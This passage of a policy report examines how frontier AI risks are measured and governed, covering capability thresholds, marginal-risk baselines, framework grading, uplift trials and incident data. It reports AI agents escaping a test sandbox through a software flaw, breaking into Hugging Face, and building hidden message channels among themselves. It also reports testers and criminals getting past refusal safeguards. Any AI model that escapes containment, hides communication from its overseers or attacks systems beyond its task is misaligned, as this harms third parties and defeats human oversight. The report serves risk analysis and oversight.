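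It is harder to show that companies hold standards back for commercial reasons. They have a motive, since a strict standard could delay a release or reveal a weakness to competitors. But secrecy can also protect the public. Publishing full tests for biological weapons could help someone build a weapon, and giving outsiders deep access to a model makes the model easier to steal. Companies have also shared some of their methods through the Frontier Model Forum, and most of the leading US developers signed the EU Code.

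The EU's AI Office can now demand information from developers, which may soon provide better evidence of whether secrecy or disagreement about methods is the bigger obstacle. If it is secrecy, the Office should be able to propose much more specific methods within a few years. If the Office gets the documents and still cannot say which tests to require, the bigger obstacle is disagreement about methods.

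### Disagreement between governments

In 2024 several governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the US, the EU and the UK but not China, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The new name may reflect different political aims, but the members kept working together and completed their first guidance on best practice in testing in July 2026.

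That makes disagreement between governments a weak explanation for the lack of common measurements. It does not explain the European delay well either, because CEN and CENELEC were working to one law with one set of aims. Disagreement matters more for risk limits, because governments that would tolerate different amounts of harm could not share a limit, even if American and European laboratories measured a model in the same way. Individual countries have not settled which risks they would accept either. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps for the UK, and the first is the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

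### Best practice before formal standards

The UK's AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026, without waiting for a formal standard. The institute argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It is particularly concerned that risks now arise earlier, while a company is still developing a model.

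Many existing practices focus on release, when a developer runs final tests and turns on filters for users' requests. These measures come too late if an agent escapes from its test environment during training. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that agents have already broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

The institute plans to work with developers and other governments' experts on technical practices for these problems, which could later inform formal standards. It does not seek to make them compulsory. The UK also relied on persuasion ahead of its AI summit in November 2023, when it encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, as its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes.

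In the US, NIST's AI centre is working in a similar way. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). They cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, stopping anything they should not be doing, checking that containment works before restarting them, and notifying the government.

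NIST has other work under way:

- On 24 November it asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise have.
- It plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and to clarify who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).
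- In July it launched a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data, as reported by Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

ISO is on a slower schedule: under its five-year cycle, the next regular reviews of its two main AI standards fall in 2028.

Guidance of this kind is easier to revise than a formal standard, and a mistake in it does less damage. But companies can ignore it, or help write it so that it describes what they already do. It could still gain some legal weight in Europe because the Code relies on accepted best practice, so a signatory would find it hard to refuse a method that most developers had adopted voluntarily.

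### What better science would solve

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., February 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems by cause: a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of what people already agree on.

There is a **lack of consensus** on how to design tests that stay valid and reproducible as models improve. The remedy is research in which laboratories try competing methods on the same models and compare the results. A binding rule would not help yet, because the regulator would not know which method to require.

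Risk limits are an example of **conflict with established risk management**. Established practice sets limits on harm, but AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. Better tests would show more accurately whether a model had reached a threshold, but they wouldn't make the threshold a limit on harm. To resolve this conflict, developers and standards bodies have to agree either to tie the thresholds to harm or to change what counts as a limit.

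Foreseeable misuse is an example of **poor implementation**. Existing standards call for organisations to consider how people might misuse a product, but Ziosi and colleagues find that most do not list the possibilities systematically. Companies need a reason to do this work rather than a new method or concept. For example, an inspector could ask for the list, or a customer could refuse to buy without it.

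The causes differ between the steps of risk management. Ziosi and colleagues list ten open problems in risk planning and attribute five to conflict with established practice, five to poor implementation and none to a lack of consensus. They list eleven in risk analysis and attribute five of them to a lack of consensus.

The evidence is therefore strongest for two of the five explanations: general-purpose models do not fit standards that start from an intended use, and researchers do not agree on how to measure the risks. Slow committees delayed the European standards and would delay a standard for general-purpose models too, but a faster committee would still have no method to standardize. Company secrecy makes the research harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

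Better science would reduce the disagreement about methods and give committees something to standardise. Governments, standards bodies and companies would still have to decide the remaining questions. For example, a reliable test could show that a model makes ransomware attacks easier, but not whether the developer or the software firm is responsible for preventing them, or how much added loss to dental practices is acceptable.

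## What do AI companies use in place of a risk estimate?

Most frontier AI companies decide whether to release a model by using the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, not by calculating how much harm the model is likely to do. They test for a dangerous ability and add safeguards if the model has it or might have it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks based on capability thresholds in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

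### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI went through all the steps with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold for some danger needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

AI companies start by naming an ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

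OpenAI then tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 percent. Because its training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

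An uncertain result is enough to trigger safeguards. In early August, before reaching a firm conclusion, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). From 7 August it monitored every use of Astra with tools, which took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). It also kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August.

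The last step is to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

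The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) treats this last decision as a separate threshold. This threshold is the closest thing most companies have to a risk limit, and they state it in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft's must "effectively reduce" potential harms.

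Astra's results show the difficulty with such phrases. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account monitoring may stop some of the rest. To judge whether that is enough, someone would need to know how many criminals will try, how often they will get past every layer and how much damage each success will do. OpenAI gave none of these figures when it explained its decision.

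The method also depends on the company not underestimating its model. Earlier in the summer, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

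### Why the same ability can carry different risks

Suppose a model can break into any office network that lacks recent security updates. As in the earlier example, each successful ransomware attack costs a small firm £40,000, and the developer's limit on added losses is £5 million a year. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Attempts per year | Share that succeed | Added losses per year |
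|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can use the model; many firms are behind on updates | 10,000 | 10% | £40 million |
| Anyone can use the model; nearly all firms are up to date | 10,000 | 1% | £4 million |
| Only vetted users have access; a few criminals get in; many firms are behind on updates | 100 | 10% | £400,000 |

The model has the same ability in all three situations, so it is on the same side of any capability threshold. But the developer would exceed its limit only in the first.

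AI companies do consider who will have access to a model. OpenAI, for example, at first gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers. The Frontier Model Forum describes release decisions as judgements that combine a model's abilities, the expected strength of its safeguards and society's resilience. But companies lack a method for combining these factors into an estimate of harm that others could check.

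One reason AI companies start with ability is that they can test for it before anyone has been hurt, while they can only guess how many criminals will use a model until it happens. They also have no record of past failures to work from, as nuclear engineers do. Microsoft's framework, which METR quotes, justifies setting thresholds in words rather than numbers by the "important flexibility" this offers while understanding of the risks is still developing.

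### How five companies define their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and the company's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December 2026. OpenAI released Astra under the second version of its framework, from April 2025. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe the versions in force in December 2025, when METR compared them.

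| Company | Example of a threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The company keeps or improves its existing safeguards and reports on the remaining risk |
| OpenAI | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | No release until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
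| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Safeguards, with conditions for halting release or development |
| Meta | The model uniquely enables an attack scenario that could lead to catastrophe | Development stops if Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| xAI | The model answers too many test questions that it should refuse | Conditions for halting release, but none for halting development |

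Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk estimate, because "expected harm" combines probability and size, but its threshold gives a figure for neither. The industry is slightly more specific about the size of harm. The Frontier Model Forum says the frameworks cover severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, though it notes that developers have no standard definition. Neither gives a probability of such an event at which a company must stop.

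Anthropic has gone furthest towards assessing the risk that remains after safeguards. Since February 2026, its policy has required it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering this risk and whether the benefits justify it. In its log of policy changes (2026), Anthropic describes these reports as ones that "quantify risk", but it states the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) in words rather than numbers. For example, it rates the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions) as "low" and calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice "very unlikely".

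### Thresholds with numbers

A few companies use numbers. METR singles out xAI and Magic, a startup that builds coding models, for relying heavily on quantitative test benchmarks.

Magic's 2024 policy required full testing for dangerous abilities if a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. An outsider could easily check whether a model was above the threshold, but programming skill is only a rough sign of danger, and leading models had passed 50 percent by 2025. ExploitBench has similarly become too easy for Astra.

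xAI's framework of August 2025 set a limit on a safeguard. To be acceptable for release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions, such as requests for help with weapons. This is a real pass mark, but it is hard to relate to harm. If a model answered 1 in 25 and each rewording of a question had an independent chance of success, a user who tried 25 rewordings would get an answer about 64 percent of the time. xAI also described its numbers as ones it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to.

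NVIDIA, which develops models as well as chips, scores a model's risk by its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. These scores can be used to rank models by risk, but they don't measure how likely harm is or how much there would be.

Anthropic has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also reaches it if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. For example, if models normally improved each year as much as they would from nine times more computing power, doubling the pace would mean improving in one year as much as they would from 81 (9 × 9) times more.

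Anthropic had to use judgement even when it had a number. Its August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than double. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. On 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion because Anthropic has not published all its forecasts.

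### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Every threshold that refers to "help" or "added" harm needs a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with that baseline, so it can look large or small depending on the baseline a company chooses.

Some companies compare their models to a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its models to a world without generative AI. Meta and Microsoft use baselines that move as new models are released. Meta looks for "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. Microsoft's baseline also includes models that are already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up.

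Suppose small firms suffer 10,000 ransomware attacks a year and five companies each release one model a year. Each company allows a new model to add at most 3 percent to the attacks that would happen anyway with the models already on the market. The first release raises the total to 10,300 and the second to 10,609. After three years and fifteen releases, the total is:

10,000 × 1.03¹⁵ ≈ 15,580 attacks a year

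This is 56 percent more than at the start, and the extra attacks cost about £223 million a year. Every company has kept to its rule, but only the first release would have passed if the companies had compared the total with the original 10,000 each time.

If the baseline for marginal risk shifts as competitors release models, it can also leave no company responsible for the harm. If two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, each can truthfully argue that withdrawing its own would change little, because criminals would switch to the other. Each model then has almost no marginal risk, even though the two together account for all the added attacks.

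Still, there is a serious case for comparing a model with its competitors. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, a company that withholds its own prevents few attacks. It also loses income and influence it might have used to make AI safer. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A fixed baseline also goes out of date as the world changes, including for reasons unrelated to AI.

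This argument depends on the company having accurate information about its rivals. It holds only if a rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as the company's own, and if one company's restraint would not encourage restraint in others. Any company that wants to release a model has an interest in believing that both conditions are met.

European railways also use a comparison. Under a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good", a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use. The European railway standard EN 50126 describes the principle as one way to decide what risk is acceptable. With GAMAB, regulators don't have to agree on an absolute limit, and they can take the baseline from railway accident records.

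But the rail principle is stricter than the way AI companies use marginal risk. A new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so risk does not rise for the same amount of traffic if each system is at least as safe as the last, whereas a new AI model is usually added to those already on the market. A rule that a release must not raise total risk would have prohibited even the first 3 percent in the ransomware example.

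Some companies limit their own use of the marginal risk argument. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model without comparable ones. But it must confirm that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

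### How companies have revised their promises

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required a sixfold margin in training scale between the models the company tested and the point where models might become dangerous. It also required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the margin and extended the interval between tests to six months.

Anthropic's reasons were practical. It had completed one round of tests three days late and thought the short interval led to rushed work. Its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and its methods could not predict such margins with confidence, so it could not show that it was meeting the number it had published. Removing the number made the policy more honest but left outsiders with less to check.

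Other changes narrowed or clarified what Anthropic had promised. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security at the time had to withstand, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. In April 2026, it specified that its threshold for AI research meant doubling the pace of progress, because readers could have thought the threshold meant doubling researchers' productivity.

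The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had repeated the company's commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists: measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and more demanding measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the more demanding measures "unilaterally" because the overall risk depends on every developer.

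The current version still requires Anthropic to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until it matches their overall safety measures. In the more likely situation, where some competitors are close behind and have weaker safeguards, it may pause but doesn't have to.

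In exchange for the weaker promise, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and grades its own progress toward those goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by someone who helped METR develop the original idea, explains that the first policies were meant to make companies build certain safeguards urgently by barring them from training a model until those safeguards existed. Public goals create some of the same pressure, but missing one doesn't stop a release.

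The research organisation GovAI considers the trade defensible. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also notes that the new reports rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

OpenAI is revising its framework too. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first results on Astra, OpenAI said it would change the framework again to cover training and release together and to suit more capable models. It released Astra about two weeks later under the existing thresholds.

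### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers used 65 weighted criteria based on Campos and colleagues' proposal, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each criterion, they gave each company a percentage score and published quotations from its framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

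Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies for each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company adopted every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
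| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance practices, such as having an executive responsible for risk or an internal audit. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy these practices from other industries, while some methods of AI risk analysis are still in development. That fits the low 39 percent for risk analysis, which means that even a company that adopted everything its peers do well would lack most of what the criteria call for.

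All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on setting a risk limit. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see that level or notice when it rises.

Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't describe a process for finding others. Companies can't use capability thresholds to find unknown risks, because they have to think of an ability before they can test for it.

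The low scores partly reflect the demanding standard. Campos and Papadatos, who co-wrote the proposal behind the criteria, also helped grade the frameworks. Someone who doubts that AI developers can usefully state probabilities would give less weight to their absence. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. So the percentages are better for comparing companies and finding gaps than for judging how safe any company is.

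Vague wording also has legal consequences. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to act "as appropriate", so a company that made precise promises would run a greater risk of a fine.

A grade for a document can also miss what the company does. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this. Someone grading OpenAI's framework could not tell from the text whether the people who apply it were still in place. In February, Anthropic weakened its written commitment to pause, but in November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of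 advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

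## Which measurements are missing between a test score and real harm?

A company whose model crosses a capability threshold knows something about what the model can do, but to estimate harm it also needs to know how much the model helps the people who use it, how often safeguards stop them, how often harm follows and how much that harm costs. The ransomware example used made-up figures for all of these. Researchers have made some progress in measuring how much models help. For the rest, the best available numbers come from narrow tests, news reports and lawsuits.

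### How much does a model help?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) recounts. But a correct answer is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the advice. To measure uplift, researchers have to watch people use the model.

The usual method is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups and give everyone the same tasks and internet access, but only one group gets the model. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar in other respects. If the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

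Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks modelled on part of virus research (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Seventy-seven could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had only the internet. Four people with the models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks.

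The ratio between the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are reasonably compatible with the models cutting novices' success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of people would finish without the models and 40 percent with them. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore gives no evidence of large uplift, but it can't rule out moderate uplift.

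The partial results are slightly more worrying. On 21 of the 22 steps tracked, people with the models were more likely to succeed. When Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

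Such knowledgeable models may have helped so little because laboratory work depends on skills that text conveys badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports another reason. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The low uplift may therefore reflect the weaknesses of mid-2025 models more than the limits of text, and a repeat with current models might not give the same result.

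Uplift looks much larger when people work only on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so more skilled users might have got better results. The design was weaker than Active Site's because ten participants answered most of the shorter questions, and they alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order instead of a random one.

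*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, trials of novices do not include the people a model would help most.

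Amazon researchers and outside specialists tested a larger group on a task between these two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had a pre-release model and others had only public tools. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Before the study, the researchers defined "material" uplift as a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale. The improvement had to appear both when people used the model to write a plan from scratch and when they used it to improve an existing one.

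The model met that definition for one of the four weapon types, but its instructions passed the study's bar for expert quality in all four. A test of the instructions alone would therefore have given a more alarming result than the trial. The definition is useful because another laboratory could apply it and compare results. However, an increase of a tenth of the grading scale does not mean a tenth more attacks. Nobody carried out the plans, so the specialists could only guess which would have worked.

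In cybersecurity, researchers can let people carry out the attack on a practice network. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience in penetration testing, or breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one from each pair to work with a coding agent based on a DeepSeek model. Each person had eight hours to find weaknesses, which experts then scored by severity. The average score was 65.95 with the agent and 26.75 without it.

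The person with the agent outscored their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. Yu and colleagues give significance tests for this result. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true share is 68 to 99 percent, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain despite the small trial. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent got past the network's outer layer into its internal machines, compared with three of the 20 without it.

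When the researchers ran the agent alone, it scored 76, more than the average person using it, but it never reached an internal machine. A ransomware gang needs to reach the machines that hold the files, so in its hands the agent would be more dangerous with a human partner than alone, although someone who saw only the scores would think the opposite.

| Trial | Participants | Main result | Safeguards during the trial |
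|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory tasks | 153 novices | Success multiplied by 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Filters for dangerous requests switched off |
| Zhang and colleagues, biology on a computer | 57 novices | Accuracy multiplied by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Safeguards in place |
| Gupta and colleagues, attack plans | 527 non-experts | Material uplift for one of four weapon types | Pre-release model; developers added safeguards afterwards |
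| Yu and colleagues, network break-ins | 40 experienced testers | Internal machines reached by 65 percent with the agent, 15 percent without | Model chosen partly because it seldom interrupted such work |

None of these trials measured harm. For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how a gain in skill would change the risk. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they expected a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. They didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to skill, which seems reasonable because an attacker also needs materials, money and a motive. But their estimate that the risk would roughly double is a judgement that no trial can check.

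### How often do safeguards fail?

The trials also show how hard it is to separate uplift from the effect of safeguards. Active Site used models without filters, so its result describes what the models could do for a novice without safeguards. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and 89.6 percent of their participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be misused. That figure measures how difficult participants found the task, not the share of dangerous requests that the models answered.

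Developers sometimes publish such a share. OpenAI's refusal rate for GPT-6 Astra implies that 8.5 percent of testers' attempts to get help with cyberattacks got past the model itself. A criminal's chance of success depends on why those attempts succeeded. If each attempt has an independent chance, as in the xAI example, someone who tries ten times succeeds at least once about 59 percent of the time. If instead certain tricks always work and all others always fail, repeating a bad trick achieves nothing, while anyone who learns a good one succeeds every time. The published figure is consistent with both cases, and real safeguards are probably somewhere in between.

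A safeguard's failure rate also depends heavily on who is attacking it. If 200 contractors each spend an hour attacking a safeguard and four get through, the failure rate is 2 percent. But if 200 members of a criminal forum attack the same safeguard and one of them posts a trick that works, all 200 can get through by the evening. The developer may discover and block the trick the next day, which brings the rate back down. A hydraulic pump's failure rate in one aircraft, by contrast, is a good guide to its rate in another, because one pump's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail.

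Testers can be more or less capable than real attackers. Professional testers may know far more about tricking models than a typical criminal, and the developer may tell them about the safeguards. But a state intelligence service may know more than the testers and have months instead of hours. To apply a published rate to another group, an analyst would need to know at least the testers' skill, how long they had, how many attempts they made and what counted as a failure. Companies might disagree, for example, on whether a partial answer to a dangerous question counts as a failure.

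Attackers can also choose their model. Yu and colleagues picked theirs partly because it supported authorised break-ins without frequent safety interruptions. Their purpose was legitimate, but a criminal can choose a model in the same way. If an attacker can choose among ten equally capable models, the failure rate of the weakest safeguard matters most, and strong safeguards on the other nine may do little to stop them.

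The most informative test would repeat an uplift trial with the safeguards on, using people who have both the skill and an incentive to defeat them. Gupta and colleagues did part of this. After they found material uplift, the developers trained the model on examples of the dangerous requests and updated its filters, and follow-up results no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is better evidence than a refusal rate because it addresses whether people can still do more with the model than without it. But the researchers restricted their trial to people with a little technical education, so the result doesn't cover trained specialists or skilled hackers.

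Developers cannot directly measure the failure rate among real criminals. They can count the requests their filters block and the misuse they later discover, but successful criminals have good reason to avoid detection.

### How often does harm happen?

Uplift and safeguards together indicate what would happen if someone tried to misuse a model, but the amount of harm also depends on how many people try. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, people with the agent reached internal machines about 4.3 times as often as those without. With the same uplift and no change in the number of attempts, the 10,000 successful attacks a year in the example would rise to about 43,000 if every ransomware gang used such an agent. They would rise by 3 percent, the figure the example assumed, if only one gang in 110 did. The uplift is the same in both cases, and researchers have no reliable count of the gangs.

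An alternative is to count harms after they happen. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects reports that people submit, mostly news articles, and its editors group reports of the same event. The OECD's monitor automatically searches the news for AI incidents. Both therefore depend on what journalists notice. A story about a well-known company's chatbot misleading a customer will probably appear in both. But they could miss an attack in which a gang used a model to write the code that locked a dental practice's records, because nobody outside the gang may ever learn that AI was involved.

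CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites a count by Stanford's AI Index of 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent on 2024. This increase doesn't establish that AI became more dangerous, because the count isn't adjusted for how much people used AI. If use tripled, incidents per use fell by almost half, but if use grew by only 20 percent, they rose by 29 percent. Better reporting could also explain some of the increase. The growth rate also depends on what is counted. CSIS cites an estimate that consumer lawsuits over AI against US businesses rose by 140 percent in 2025, more than twice as fast as incidents.

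Aviation calculates accident rates by dividing accidents by flight hours, but there is no agreed equivalent for AI. Developers could count requests, but a request to translate a recipe poses almost no danger, while one request to an agent with internet access may lead to hours of unsupervised work. Hours of agent activity might be a better measure for accidents in which an agent exceeds its instructions. They would be a poor measure for deliberate misuse, which depends on how many users intend harm, and such users are rare and secretive.

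Laws may soon provide a more systematic source of incident data. Under the EU Code of Practice, companies report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The Californian reports are confidential, however, and the state doesn't have to produce its first anonymised summary until after 1 January 2027. California's definition also focuses on severe events, mainly those involving death or injury, so it will exclude many near misses. In aviation, near misses are far more common than accidents and give investigators much more to learn from.

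The best-documented AI incident so far happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had disabled some safeguards to see their full abilities. It ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and the rest of the company's network. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages, and used it to get out. Once they had internet access, they broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to solve the test, and OpenAI had not intended the escape or the break-in.

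There were warning signs before the break-in. In May, agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to send each other messages, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes a message board that emerged among the agents and that they rebuilt after it was gone. Before the break-in, none of these events would have appeared in a public database, although they are the kind of near miss a safety engineer would hope to learn from.

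The incident shows that a capable model can escape from a test environment and attack another company without anyone telling it to. Before July, someone could have put the probability of this close to zero. The incident also exposed specific weaknesses that OpenAI could then fix. Engineers learn similar things from a single crash, without needing statistics.

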